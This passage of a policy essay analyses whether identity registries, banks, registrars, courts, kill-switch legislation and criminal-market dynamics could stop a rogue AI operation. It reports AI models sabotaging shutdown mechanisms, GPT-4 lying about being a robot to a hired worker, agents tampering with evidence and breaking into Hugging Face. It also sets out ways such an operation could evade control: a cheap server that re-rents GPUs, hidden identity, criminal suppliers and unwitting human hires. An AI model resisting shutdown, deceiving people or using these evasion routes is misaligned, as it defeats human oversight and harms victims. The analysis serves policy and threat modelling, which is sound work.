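All these checks test for a human, but an agent can pass them with a human's login. Tang and Saadé observe that identity on the internet centers on accounts. An agent may log in once and then take thousands of actions, on several services and for more than one principal. Banks already face a version of this problem. The consultant Zor Gorelov suggests in the American Banker article *Looking beyond KYC, banks now need to 'know your agent'* that anti-money-laundering rules may require banks to link every agent to a verified customer.

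Hadfield and colleagues describe the most detailed design, which came from an August 2026 workshop of 25 people from AI companies, universities and standards bodies. An agent would register through a third party, which would record the legal person responsible for it and issue an identifier. As with a license plate, a stranger could not tell from the identifier who was responsible, but someone the agent had harmed could have the registry trace it.

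The registry would also hold a profile of the agent, listing the models it runs on, the person it acts for and what that person has authorized. A seller could ignore the profile for a small purchase or demand to see part of it before a large one. Hadfield and colleagues compare this to needing identification to open a bank account but not to pay in cash, and they suggest requiring identification to rent AI chips. The scheme must also handle agents that split into copies or merge, which human customers do not do.

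Hadfield and colleagues say that their registration scheme for AI agents needs no new law and could start with voluntary adoption. Voluntary registration would be enough to identify honest agents, whose owners want sellers to trust them. A rogue agent wouldn't register, so the scheme affects it only if sellers turn unregistered agents away. Even then, it could claim to be human, so humans would have to prove that they are human. Hadfield and colleagues list this among the drawbacks. An identifier for agents can't be much more reliable than the identity checks on people, some of which can be passed with a phone code that costs 26 cents.

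A rogue agent could also register under a stolen name. The registry would then trace the harm to the victim of the identity theft.

### Should self-sovereign agents have a legal place?

The workshop's design requires every agent to have a responsible person, so an agent without one can't register. Dean Ball, who writes Hyperdimensional, would give agents without a responsible person a separate category in the identity system he proposes. Lawful ones could trade, and authorities could blacklist criminal ones and freeze their assets. Ball would still restrict what any of them could do in the physical world. For example, he doesn't want them to buy up the houses on his street and bulldoze them, and he might let only agents with a responsible human operate construction equipment.

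He thinks that shutting all self-sovereign agents out of the lawful economy would push them into crime, and he compares this to the War on Drugs, which he believes made the drug trade worse. He considers such agents inevitable whatever the law says, so he sees the practical question as how they will earn their living. Hadfield and colleagues share part of this worry, warning that tight limits on agents' access to payments could drive the agents to cryptocurrency.

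The best reply to Ball is that exclusion would change the behavior of few agents. An agent that reliably obeys the law will run out of money and stop when it loses its lawful income. One that is willing to commit fraud will do so whenever it pays better, registered or not. Only agents that would commit crimes but prefer honest work at similar pay would respond as Ball expects. The drug comparison is also imperfect, because drug users go on wanting drugs after a ban, while the number of self-sovereign agents depends partly on whether they can pay their bills.

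Blacklisting may also be a weak threat. An agent that loses its registration loses its future lawful income, and Ball expects competition to push the price of online piecework down to subsistence. If honest work only covers an agent's costs, the agent has almost nothing to lose. In the worked example, fraud brings in $220 a day more than the chips cost, or $4,400 over 20 days. A registered agent that expected to last that long would choose honest work only if fraud put at least $4,400 at risk, perhaps as a deposit. But a deposit that large would keep out many poor, honest agents, which Ball wants to avoid.

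Registration might even help agents that commit crimes, since an agent in good standing could rent chips at lawful prices until someone caught it. A 25% markup on the same chips would cost the example instance an extra $120 a day, more than half of its surplus.

Ball's proposal is stronger as a way to detect rogue agents. If honest self-sovereign agents had somewhere to register, an unregistered one would look more suspicious, and investigators could concentrate on a smaller group. This would work even if agents didn't respond to incentives, but only if most sellers checked for registration. Ball doubts that the US government could build such a system.

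The exclusion he warns about is already largely in place. An agent with no human behind it can't lawfully open an ordinary bank account or sign a lease, so if exclusion does push agents into crime, it should do so starting with the first self-sovereign agents.

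## The argument that these chokepoints bind AI as tightly as human criminals

A rogue AI operation would have to get most of its supplies from the same companies as a human gang, so methods that work against gangs might work about as well against an AI. Denton's case for using payments as an off-switch relies on much of this reasoning. Written out, the argument has five premises:

1. The operation needs computing power, cloud accounts, domain names, payments and a legal identity without pause.
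2. The suppliers of these inputs answer to some state's law.
3. The suppliers can recognize misuse.
4. They act faster than the operation replaces what it loses.
5. An AI has no advantage over a human criminal on any of these points.

Only the last premise compares an AI with a human, and it could be right even if the others were partly wrong. For example, if registrars are slow to suspend anyone's domain names, they constrain an AI as little as a human. The argument therefore shows at most that the law would limit rogue AIs as well as it already limits gangs, mostly by keeping them small.

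### Needing supplies without pause

Computing power is the only one of the five inputs that an AI needs every minute it operates. Only some crimes need a domain name. An operation needs a legal identity mainly on the day it opens an account, and it can go weeks between payments.

An AI's need for computing is stricter than any need a gang has, because an AI that loses its last machine stops running and can't look for another. Gang members who lose their servers can live on savings while they look for new ones.

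However, the operation doesn't need an expensive machine all the time. The files of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, the open-weight model from the earlier examples, would cost about $3 a month to store at ordinary cloud prices. A small program on a cheap server could hold the keys to the operation's money and rent new GPUs when the old ones disappear. Police who seized the GPUs would also have to find the cheap server, which would be much harder to notice.

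### The reach of the law

Nearly every supplier answers to some state's law, but it may not be the state that wants to stop the operation. Courts also disagree about how far their orders should reach. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), an article about who has the power to halt an AI system that is already running, contrasts two rulings on Google's search results. Canada's Supreme Court upheld an order to remove results worldwide, while the EU's Court of Justice declined to require worldwide removal.

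A government can ask another government for help, but this is slow. A 2013 review for President Obama estimated that the United States took an average of about ten months to answer foreign requests for digital evidence. Human criminals benefit from this delay, but an agent that can set itself up in another country within hours would benefit more, unless the foreign supplier acts on a complaint without waiting for its government.

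A state can cut off access to an AI model quickly when the supplier is in its own country and willing to comply. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. According to an Axios report that Perez cites, Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. It couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone and didn't restore full access until July 1. Any rogue operation using those models would have lost them that day. Perez points out that the order was an export-control measure and didn't rely on any AI-specific law.

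Suppliers of open-weight models cannot withdraw access to them, so the law would have to act on the chips. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) lists the tools governments would need to halt AI development and grades how ready each one is. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis work at MIRI, which favors such a halt, and they too see computing power as the main place to intervene. They rate tracking chip shipments, inspecting data centers and monitoring whole data centers as technically ready. They give their lowest grade to monitoring individual chips through built-in hardware, monitoring through software, and controlling consumer computers.

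The tools that are ready could catch a government or company with thousands of chips, but catching a rogue operation with one or two would take tools that aren't ready. Barnett and colleagues hope consumer computers could stay exempt, unless advanced models have already spread or dangerous work needs little computing. They don't discuss crime, but much crime needs little computing.

### Recognizing misuse

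A supplier only has to notice that something is wrong, which is easier than finding out who is responsible. In July 2026, Hugging Face detected and stopped the break-in by OpenAI's agents without knowing where it came from. Its defenses would have worked the same way against a human intruder.

A supplier also does not need the agent's cooperation to cut it off. Perez describes an experiment in which some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs so that they could finish a task. But a model's output does nothing until a program carries it out, and ordinary measures such as closing an account or cutting a connection can stop that program even if the model resists. A cloud company can switch off a rented machine from outside, where the agent has no control. An agent that has broken into the company's own systems might be able to prevent this, but most rogue agents would first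 need to be capable enough to break in.

Recognition fails more often because nothing looks wrong, as when a rented GPU is running an ordinary language model, than because someone has tampered with the evidence. An agent can tamper with evidence, as the one in AISI's test did, but so can a human criminal.

Governments are in a harder position than suppliers because they often need to know who is behind an attack. RAND, a research organization that advises the US government, ran an exercise four times in which participants played the president's senior security advisers after rogue AI agents had launched a global cyberattack. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports that participants wanted above all to identify the source quickly, because they preferred incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI. Many thought an effective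 response to a rogue AI might be nearly impossible because the agents had spread so far.

The exercise's pessimism comes partly from its scenario, which began after the agents had already spread around the world. An exercise that began with one agent and three rented servers might have ended differently. But governments would need to identify the attacker in other scenarios too. A bank can freeze an account without knowing who opened it, but a president who doesn't know who is attacking can't decide whether to retaliate, negotiate or ask Beijing for help. This is a reason to leave the early response to suppliers such as banks.

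### Acting without a defendant

Criminal courts try people, and a rogue AI operation may involve nobody they can try. Authorities have two older legal ways to act when they can't find the culprit.

The government can proceed against property instead of a person. In an American civil forfeiture case, it sues the property itself and must show that the property is probably connected to a crime. In 2020 it sued "approximately 69,370 Bitcoin" that a hacker, identified in the court papers only as Individual X, had taken from Silk Road, an online drug market. Anyone who says the property is theirs can come to court, and if nobody does, the government usually wins by default. An AI isn't a legal person and can't file a claim, so it should be easier to beat than a human owner, unless it controls a company that can file for it.

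The case also shows the limit of this method. Individual X had agreed to give the bitcoin up, and an AI might not.

There is also a legal gap. Forfeiture laws generally require an offense, and American fraud law punishes "whoever" carries out a scheme with the intent to defraud. No court appears to have decided whether an offense exists if no person had that intent. Money that an agent earned by selling fake goods might therefore be harder to seize than stolen money, which the victim still has a right to. Prosecutors could often avoid the problem by pointing to a related human crime, such as selling the agent a stolen identity.

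The other method is a civil order against unknown people, whom American courts call John Does. In February 2010 Microsoft sued 27 John Does who ran Waledac, a network of infected computers that sent spam. It asked the judge to act without warning them so that they would not have time to move. The judge ordered VeriSign, the registry for .com, to cut off 277 domain names that Waledac used to send instructions. VeriSign had done nothing wrong, but it controlled the names and was based in Virginia, where Microsoft had sued. Microsoft then tried to notify the defendants, but none came to defend the network, and the court later transferred the names to Microsoft.

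Courts have also authorized the seizure and replacement of servers. In March 2011, US marshals helped Microsoft seize servers from five hosting companies to shut down Rustock, another spam network. The next month, in a case against 13 John Does, a court let the US government replace the servers that controlled Coreflood, which stole banking passwords. The replacement server sent infected machines a command to stop running the malware.

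A plaintiff could use the same procedure against a rogue AI operation without knowing that no person was behind it. If it later emerged that the John Does did not exist, a judge might doubt that there had ever been a case to decide, but the domain names would already be offline. English courts also grant injunctions against "persons unknown", and in 2022 a judge let a fraud victim serve papers by sending a crypto token to the thieves' wallets, a method that would reach an AI as easily as a person.

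All of these orders work by telling a lawful company what to do, so they affect an AI and a human about equally. Perez notes that however quickly a judge signs an order, investigators must first detect the threat and find the machines or names to target, and the harm continues while they look.

### How often somebody stops a harmful AI

The weakest of the first four premises is that suppliers act faster than an operation can replace its losses. The earlier evidence on domain names and bank accounts is mixed. Perez tests the premise more broadly, though indirectly, by studying how often anyone stops an AI system that is causing harm.

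Perez used the AI Incident Database, a public catalog of reported harms and near harms that a nonprofit maintains. He developed his coding rules on 80 incidents, then had two models from rival companies, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, separately code the other 1,400. For each incident, the models recorded whether the AI was central to the harm, what stopped the system, if anything did, and whether it could have been stopped. He settled disagreements by rules he had fixed beforehand and decided some of the harder cases himself. He excluded 187 incidents in which the AI was incidental.

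| What stopped the system | Incidents | Share of the 1,213 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 972 | 80% |
| The developer or operator withdrew it | 76 | 6% |
| A government agency | 58 | 5% |
| A court | 41 | 3% |
| A platform or cloud provider cut it off | 34 | 3% |
| A technical cutoff inside the system | 32 | 3% |

The kind of suppliers the chokepoint argument depends on made only 34 of the 241 stops. Developers and operators made more than twice as many, but a rogue operation has no operator who might withdraw it.

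The 80% figure makes the outlook seem worse than it is. Perez doesn't count an incident as stopped if the harm was complete before anyone acted. When a security robot in a Silicon Valley shopping mall hit a small child, the mall docked its robots within days, but the incident counts as unstopped. The database also misses most systems that someone quietly halted before they hurt anyone. The figure also comes with no human comparison. Most frauds by people are complete before the police arrive, so an equally low rate of stops for AI would fit the claim that AI and human criminals face similar constraints.

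The coding is fairly uncertain too. The two models agreed on what had stopped the system in about 80% of incidents, and on whether a stop was feasible in only about 60%. Perez rechecked 24 incidents on which the models had agreed, most of them difficult, and changed the coding of five.

Perez judged that 632 of the 972 unstopped incidents could have been stopped if not for a lack of legal authority (506 incidents) or technology (126). This result depends heavily on deepfakes and similar content, which his rules classify as a legal gap, so it may be weaker support for new laws than it seems.

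The pattern is different for agentic systems, which pursue a goal over several steps with little supervision. Somebody stopped 38 of the 120 agentic incidents, or 32%, compared with 18% for systems without that autonomy. Perez's counts imply that in 47 of the other 82, a means of stopping the system was available but nobody used it. The technology was missing in 30, and the legal authority was missing in only five.

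For agents, the most common failure was that people with the power to act didn't use it. This weakens the claim that suppliers act quickly, and a new legal power wouldn't fix the problem by itself. But two thirds of the agentic incidents involved physical harm, often from vehicles or robots, and Perez considers his classification of autonomy less reliable than the rest. He found only two cases in the whole database of a system resisting a stop. A robotaxi pulled away from a police officer, and the chatbot Grok kept inserting a political topic into its answers after its operators first tried to correct it.

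### Stopping powers in AI law

Perez also examined forty laws, standards and company policies on AI, mostly from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contain a binding requirement about stopping an AI system, and only three of those, the EU's AI Act, one Korean law and Vietnam's AI law, provide for halting a system while it runs. The EU leaves that decision to the companies and people using the system. Korea lets the head of any central government agency demand an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to life, but Perez doubts that a power spread across the whole government would work in an emergency.

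None of the forty fully specifies who should coordinate a stop, what evidence to preserve, and when the system may restart. The restart decision is easier for a rogue operation, because nobody needs it to resume.

This weakens the argument less than it seems to, because Perez left out laws that regulate older activities, even where AI now takes part in them. The forty therefore don't include the rules that would let a bank freeze an account, a registrar suspend a domain name or a judge order VeriSign to act, all of which apply whether or not the customer is an AI. But general law imposes no duty to act quickly. For example, Microsoft had to sue before VeriSign cut off Waledac's domain names.

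### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill from Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, would require large AI companies to keep the technical ability to stop a model from answering, cut off users, suspend particular accounts, and shut the model down.

The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these steps after deciding that a "covered incident" had occurred. Such incidents include an AI sabotaging a lawful instruction to shut down, hiding its actions from a monitoring system, or pursuing a goal its developer or operator didn't intend. Unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or does $100 million in damage also counts. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and records, warn its users where practicable, and confirm that it had complied. It could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but the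 order would stay in force in the meantime. Defying an order could cost $20 million a day.

According to Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, the company would carry out the order, and officials would have no direct access to its servers. The government's power therefore works only where a company still controls the model. That would cover a rogue operation on a hosted model. The provider can already ban such an operation, and the bill would penalize the provider for refusing an order.

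The bill would not reach an operation running open weights. It applies to systems whose development used more than $100 million of computing, and to companies that offer those systems to others and earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. Even a company that met both tests couldn't switch off copies on other people's machines. The bill would be most useful just before a model escaped, because one of its triggers is a model gaining unauthorized access to its own weights.

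The incident that prompted the bill might fall outside it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that covered incidents must happen outside structured testing, while the Hugging Face break-in began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI hadn't released. A lawyer could argue that the test ended when the agents left their controlled environment, since the bill defines one type of testing by its use of such an environment. It would be harder to argue that the incident meets the bill's requirement that a company offer the model to others.

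Timing is another problem, because companies would have 15 days to report an incident and the Hugging Face attack took three. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which generally favors light regulation, said the government was very unlikely to be able to use such a law immediately against an intrusion. He also worried that companies would do only the minimum required. His doubts about speed seem reasonable, although the Commerce Department's 90-minute deadline for Anthropic suggests that a government can move quickly once it has decided to.

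The bill had not left the House Homeland Security Committee by late November 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the new members take office on January 3. MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Say Slowing Down AI Development Is Not an Option* reported in October that Brett Guthrie, a Republican, also supports requiring a kill switch. If the bill fails, Lieu would have to reintroduce it, though by then he would be in the House Democratic leadership. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), expects the new Democratic majorities to press for AI safety laws but is uncertain of the outcome because a Republican will still be president.

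Perez would put a public emergency power at the infrastructure layer as well, so that authorities could give orders to the companies that run the machines. He also wants a duty to maintain the ability to halt an agent at every site where somebody can do so. The infrastructure power would do more against an operation on rented GPUs than a power over developers, though it still wouldn't reach stolen machines whose owners didn't know about the intruder.

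### Where an AI is worse off than a gang, and where it is better off

The remaining premise, that an AI has no advantage over a human criminal, holds for only some of the five dependencies.

| Dependency | How tightly it binds an AI, compared with a gang | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Tighter | People can plan and work without renting GPUs |
| Cloud accounts | About equal | Agents can apply more often but have more trouble with identity checks |
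| Domain names | Looser | Agents can replace a name sooner, usually without documents |
| Payments | Tighter for bank money, looser for cryptocurrency | Banks want a name, but an AI may never need to convert its cryptocurrency |
| Legal identity | Tighter | An AI has no real documents to fall back on |

Identity is probably an AI's greatest disadvantage compared with a criminal gang. A gang with no false passports can still use the name of a member the police don't know. An AI has no face or birth record of its own, so it has to forge, steal or borrow an identity for every strict check. Its copies also tend to fail together, since a bank that learns to spot one copy's forgeries can probably spot the others'.

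An AI also lacks a home country. Russia's constitution forbids the extradition of its citizens, so a Russian hacker who stays at home is fairly safe from foreign police. No state has a similar duty to an AI. But a government that tolerates a bulletproof host also protects the host's customers, human or not, which reduces the AI's disadvantage. A government might also protect a useful AI, but if officials began to direct it, the operation would no longer be rogue.

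However, an AI can retry very cheaply. Suppose 2% of applications with a false identity succeed, so it takes 50 attempts on average to open one account. A person whose time costs $10 per attempt would spend an average of $500 per account, while an agent using 50 cents of computing per attempt would spend $25.

A supplier can remove most of this advantage by charging for each attempt. With a nonrefundable $20 fee, the person pays $1,500 per account and the agent $1,025. In the worked example, the fee would roughly double the agent's setup cost, and an instance at lawful prices would have to last about nine days instead of five to repay that cost. An honest customer would pay $20 once. A check that an AI can't pass, such as one that requires a real passport's chip and its owner's face, makes cheap attempts worthless.

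An AI's copies can also run in dozens of countries at once, without the supervision that limits a gang's reach. Police can respond by acting in all of them on the same day. In January 2021, police from eight countries took over the servers of Emotet, the malware service that Conti later relied on. Emotet was back by November, even though its human operators could fear arrest.

A rogue AI's largest advantage over human criminals is that there would be nobody to arrest. After a takedown, a human operator can replace the lost servers and domain names unless he is arrested. Peter Levashov, a Russian who later admitted to running the Waledac botnet, built another called Kelihos after Microsoft's lawsuit in 2010. Microsoft disrupted Kelihos in September 2011, but new versions appeared. It ended in April 2017, when Spanish police arrested Levashov while he was on holiday in Barcelona and the US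 government took control of the network.

For those seven years, authorities could seize Levashov's domain names but couldn't arrest him. Chokepoints limited him without stopping him. They would have to work better against a rogue AI, which authorities could never arrest.

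## The argument that criminal markets would route around the chokepoints

A gang that can't open a bank account can usually buy the use of somebody else's. A rogue AI operation could try the same thing each time a gatekeeper refused it. Crime-as-a-service markets, in which criminals sell tools, hosting, identities and money laundering to other criminals, exist to serve people whom lawful suppliers turn away. Bulletproof hosts are one example. Ball's worry that exclusion would push agents into crime takes for granted that such markets would serve agents too. The argument has five premises:

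1. Somebody sells every input that lawful suppliers refuse.
2. An AI can buy these inputs without the seller learning that it is an AI.
3. Sellers who did learn wouldn't care.
4. When the authorities close a market, its trade soon moves to others.
5. The price stays low enough for the operation to keep running.

Some of these can fail without much harm to the argument. A market that takes a month to recover only delays an operation, but one essential input that nobody sells could stop it.

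### How much of cybercrime is for sale

In *Plug and Prey?* (2018), van Wegberg, Tajalizadehkhoob and colleagues studied eight anonymous online markets, from the first Silk Road in 2011 to AlphaBay in 2017. They listed 13 components that criminals need for common schemes such as ransomware and card fraud, and looked for sellers of each. Because only buyers can leave reviews on these markets, the researchers counted each review as a sale, so their revenue figures are minimums. The table lists the categories that an AI operation might want.

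| What was for sale | Listings | Sellers | Revenue, 2011–2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash-out (stolen card details, accounts, ways to turn cryptocurrency into cash) | 12,125 | 2,076 | $7,864,318 |
| Fake passports and IDs, counterfeit money | 3,386 | 815 | $2,877,184 |
| Websites, private connections and hacked servers | 664 | 293 | $286,405 |
| Email lists and spam services | 550 | 216 | $97,280 |
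| Phone lines, numbers and hacked phone accounts | 261 | 148 | $74,587 |
| Malware | 310 | 162 | $57,598 |
| Hosting | 20 | 15 | $1,182 |
| Code that alters a bank's web page for a victim, malicious JavaScript, customer support | None found | None found | None found |

Cash-out brought in 93% of the revenue from components, which exclude the fake documents because van Wegberg and colleagues class those as retail goods. The best-selling cash-out listings offered stolen card details, computer-generated card numbers, and guides to making money or recruiting mules. Bank logins and PayPal accounts sold less. A fraudulent shop needs an account that can take card payments, and stolen cards only help it spend money.

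Van Wegberg and colleagues found that sales of components on these markets came to only about $2 million in 2016, a surprisingly small sum given that the FBI put ransomware profits at over $1 billion that year. If newcomers could assemble a ransomware business from parts, such profits should have drawn many more of them into the market. The researchers conclude that commoditization, the sale of criminal services as standard goods, is "spottier" than people had assumed, and that criminals still face bottlenecks when they outsource critical parts of a crime.

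Their data cover only part of the underground economy, leaving out private deals, invitation-only forums, subscriptions and most trade in other languages. Their estimate of AlphaBay's total sales is about half the figure in the US government's court filing, though they think the government counted some money twice.

The three components that nobody sold would be less of an obstacle to an AI than to a human novice. Van Wegberg and colleagues use the economic idea that a firm chooses between making a component and buying it. Criminals can buy standard goods from strangers, but they tend to make anything that has to fit one particular job, or get it from partners they trust. The missing components consist of code and conversation, which an AI agent could produce itself, but it can't produce a bank account, a passport or a GPU.

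Criminal markets have since become better at supplying some of these. In *The evolving threat landscape* (2026), Europol, the EU's police agency, reports that general marketplaces are shrinking while smaller ones specialize in bank accounts, card data, stolen network logins, or tools for bypassing one-time passwords. Chainalysis, a cryptocurrency-tracing company, found that sellers of scam technology received at least $375.9 million in 2024, according to The Hacker News' *Tudou Guarantee Marketplace* (2026). This measure differs from van Wegberg and colleagues' count, but a gap this large probably reflects real growth.

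The first premise is therefore nearly right for the inputs of a scam, but weakest for computing power. Hosting was the smallest category in the older markets, and published accounts of the newer ones don't mention GPUs for running large models. An operation would more likely steal GPUs or rent them from small lawful suppliers that ask few questions.

### What a seller knows about the buyer

Buyers and sellers on anonymous markets write to each other under invented names and pay in cryptocurrency, so having no face would not put an AI at a disadvantage. AI agents can also hide what they are in conversation. In a 2023 test, GPT-4 asked a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs, to solve a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 said it had a vision impairment, and he gave it the answer. Researchers had set up the exchange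 and helped GPT-4 with parts of it.

Closed forums are harder to enter. Europol describes users moving from large open forums to smaller, invitation-only ones, where administrators vet members. To join one, an AI would need an existing member to vouch for it, or would have to buy or steal an established account and fool the owner's contacts.

If a seller did find out, they would mainly worry about the police. Criminal markets exclude trade that attracts attention. Most dark-web drug markets refuse to list fentanyl. Europol calls Archetyp, which police closed in June 2025, one of the few that allowed it. In May 2021, days after a ransomware attack shut down Colonial Pipeline, a major American fuel pipeline, several Russian-language forums banned advertisements for ransomware, but gangs kept recruiting there in vaguer terms. Markets might also ban sales to a rogue AI that was in the news, which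 would make buying more difficult but wouldn't prevent it.

Sellers also have a reason to avoid some AI customers. If an agent ran on a hosted model, the model's provider would see everything a seller wrote to it, and few sellers could tell which agents did.

A seller might also welcome an AI customer because it looks easy to rob. A seller who suspects that the buyer is an AI agent can hide instructions in a product description, telling it to confirm delivery or send its money elsewhere. The premise that sellers don't care whether a buyer is an AI addresses only the risk that they would refuse to sell, not the risk that they would steal from it.

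### Cheating, escrow and reputation

Criminals often cheat each other. Florêncio and Herley argued in 2009 that "rippers", sellers who take the money and deliver nothing, in effect tax every trade in open chat-room markets. They also argued that skilled criminals avoid these markets and deal with people they know. If one purchase in five produces nothing, each successful purchase costs 25% more on average, and if one in three fails, it costs 50% more.

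Marketplaces reduce cheating by holding the buyer's payment in escrow until the goods arrive. On guarantee marketplaces, which are networks of Telegram chat groups, each merchant also leaves a deposit with the operator, who can use it to compensate a cheated customer. These protections suit an AI unusually well because it has few other ways to make a supplier deliver.

But escrow requires trusting the market's operator, who may disappear with everyone's money. Europol calls such exit scams endemic and says administrators increasingly plan their shutdowns in advance. An operation that paid for a month of supplies through one market could lose the whole payment.

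Reputation is the other safeguard. In *Go See a Specialist?* (2020), van Wegberg, Miedema and colleagues found that the seller's profile predicted which cybercrime products sold well better than the product's features did. According to Computable, a Dutch technology news site, van Wegberg describes the typical seller as a seasoned professional with a refund policy and customer support.

An AI that only buys from criminal markets needs little reputation, because it pays in advance. It needs more if it wants credit, access to a closed forum, or customers for data it has stolen. Agents could build a good record by paying promptly for months, which takes little skill. Many copies could share one account, but a mistake by one copy would then damage the reputation of all of them.

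The short lives of markets are a bigger obstacle. Europol says that markets no longer have time to build up many users, and that mistrust among them is widespread. A record earned on one market may be worth nothing after that market closes, and a newcomer who claims to have been a respected customer elsewhere looks much like a scammer. AI agents may make this worse for everyone, since they can write convincing fake reviews at almost no cost.

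### Agents that hire people

An AI could buy labor as well as goods. Hu and Fangting summarize Krook's argument about an AI "criminal mastermind" that plans an offense and hires people through job platforms to carry out small parts of it. Because none of them knows the whole plan, they lack the guilty knowledge that most crimes require, and the law doesn't treat the AI as capable of a guilty mind. In Hu and Fangting's own fictional scenario, the agent also hires people to pass face scans on its behalf.

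Legal platforms have begun to make it easier for AI agents to hire people. RentAHuman, a website that opened in early 2026, invites agents to pay people for errands. The site shows how easily agents could find workers, but it is weak evidence of how a rogue operation would behave because its agents normally have human sponsors. There appears to be no publicly confirmed case of an agent hiring people for a crime on its own initiative.

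Krook's argument doesn't remove one drawback of unwitting workers, which is that they have less reason to hide evidence from police. A guilty accomplice may not talk until police offer him leniency, but someone who thought he was doing an ordinary errand will probably show them his messages and payment records without a deal.

### Huione Guarantee and its successors

The largest recent test of whether criminal markets recover after a shutdown is Huione Guarantee, a guarantee marketplace that opened in 2021 as part of the Cambodian conglomerate Huione Group. Its merchants sold stolen personal data, SIM cards, fake investment websites, and the use of mules' bank accounts, mostly to people running online scams. It handled at least $31 billion, according to *Multi-Billion Dollar Guarantee Marketplaces Exploit Stablecoins for Scams*, a commentary from the British security think tank RUSI, while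 AlphaBay handled about $1 billion.

The commentary's author, Tom Robinson, founded Elliptic, which sells cryptocurrency tracing. Elliptic's estimates count money passing through the market's wallets, and some of that money may not be criminal. Telegram, for example, has defended guarantee markets as a way for Chinese users to move money past capital controls. CryptoRank reports that FinCEN gave a far smaller figure for money laundered through Huione Group, over $4 billion from August 2021 to January 2025. Even that is about 500 times what criminals spent on components across all eight markets that van Wegberg and colleagues studied.

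In May 2025, FinCEN began the process of naming Huione Group a "primary money laundering concern". Telegram then banned thousands of Huione Guarantee's channels, and the market announced it was closing. FinCEN finalized its rule in October, which cut the group off from American banks.

Most of the trade had already moved by then. Huione had bought 30% of another marketplace, Tudou Guarantee, in December 2024 and told its merchants to go there. One month after the closure, Elliptic found no lasting fall in the total volume of guarantee markets, according to CryptoSlate's *Dark market activity on Telegram persists despite $27B Huione ban*. Some merchants had copied their listings to several markets. TRM Labs, another tracing company, reported much the same in *How Telegram's Ban on Huione and Xinbi Has Reshaped the Guarantee Services*. Transactions at Huione Pay, the payment business that Tudou's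 merchants also used, jumped by 50% and then settled about 10% above their earlier level.

Tudou processed another $14.6 billion before it stopped in January 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Scam Marketplace Tudou Guarantee Shutters Telegram Ops* reports that Elliptic linked Tudou's collapse to action against the Prince Group, a Cambodian company that the US and UK had sanctioned over scam compounds. Prince's chairman, Chen Zhi, was arrested in a joint Cambodian and Chinese operation on January 6. In April, China secured the extradition of the chairman of Huione Group, which Chinese authorities called a subsidiary of Prince.

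Xinbi Guarantee gained the most from the two closures. Telegram had banned its channels in May 2025 too, but Xinbi opened new ones and Telegram let them stay. By 2026 Xinbi had more than half a million users and handled $35 million a day. Britain sanctioned it in March 2026, and the United States followed on September 9. According to the US Treasury's *Treasury Cracks Down on Transnational Criminal Organization Behind Cyber Scam Operations* (2026), criminals had moved their business from Huione to Xinbi, which had handled over $24 billion since about 2022.

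The September action was broader than the earlier bans. In *US disrupts Xinbi Guarantee marketplace fueling the cyber scam economy*, Reddick (2026) reports that a court authorized the seizure of Xinbi's Telegram channels, and that the government seized $52.8 million from 52 wallets, including two that collected payments from merchants. Tether, which issues the stablecoin Xinbi used, helped with the seizure of the funds. More than 4,600 vendors were on the platform the week before, and it isn't yet clear where they have gone. Robinson expected Xinbi to try to relaunch but thought sanctions would make this very difficult.

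Smaller markets on the dark web also recover quickly. After police closed Archetyp in June 2025, two other large markets shut down, apparently because their administrators feared being next. A new one opened in July with 41,942 listings and had 63,979 by the end of November. Van Wegberg and colleagues found that the trade in criminal components also grew from 2012 to 2017, despite several closures.

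So the fourth premise has good support, with two qualifications. Huione's merchants could move because the owner had prepared a replacement five months earlier, and an unexpected shutdown might have disrupted them more. The number of listings also recovers faster than trust does, which matters to a buyer that relies on its reputation.

### Markets that police ran

Customers leave a market when police close it, so police sometimes keep one open. In June 2017, after German police arrested the two administrators of Hansa, a dark-web market, Dutch police secretly took it over and ran it for 27 days. In early July, the FBI and its partners took AlphaBay, another market, offline, and Europol counted an eightfold rise in new members at Hansa as AlphaBay's users looked for a replacement. The Dutch police recorded passwords and messages, and collected about 10,000 buyers' addresses.

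Hansa's closure affected its sellers for longer than ordinary closures do. Researchers at TNO, a Dutch institute, found that most sellers who fled AlphaBay soon appeared on other markets. Those who fled Hansa either did not reappear or changed their identities so thoroughly that the researchers couldn't recognize them, which also meant giving up their reviews.

Van de Laarschot and van Wegberg's *Risky Business?* (2021) used Hansa's records to study its sellers' security habits. It found poor habits among every type of seller, but more among sellers of digital goods, the group a rogue AI operation would be buying from, than among drug dealers.

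Police have also set up fake suppliers. Britain's National Crime Agency disclosed in March 2023 that it had been running fake booter sites, which thousands of people had visited.

A trap of this kind could do more damage to an AI operation than to a human buyer. A person who rents a server from an undercover officer reveals his internet address and perhaps his habits, while an agent that moves onto the server hands over its notes, its keys and a working copy of itself. The agent has few ways to detect the trap, because the police can offer the same good price, quick delivery and polite service it would expect from an honest criminal host.

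### The price of buying illegally

Many inputs, such as phone codes and borrowed identities, cost so little that a markup for illegality hardly matters. A markup like MaxiDed's would seriously burden only an operation that spends most of its revenue on chips.

The posted price also leaves out losses from cheating. If a host charges 30% extra and the buyer loses one prepaid month in ten, the real markup is about 44%. Buyers can reduce the loss by ordering in small amounts, but this means more deals and more exposure.

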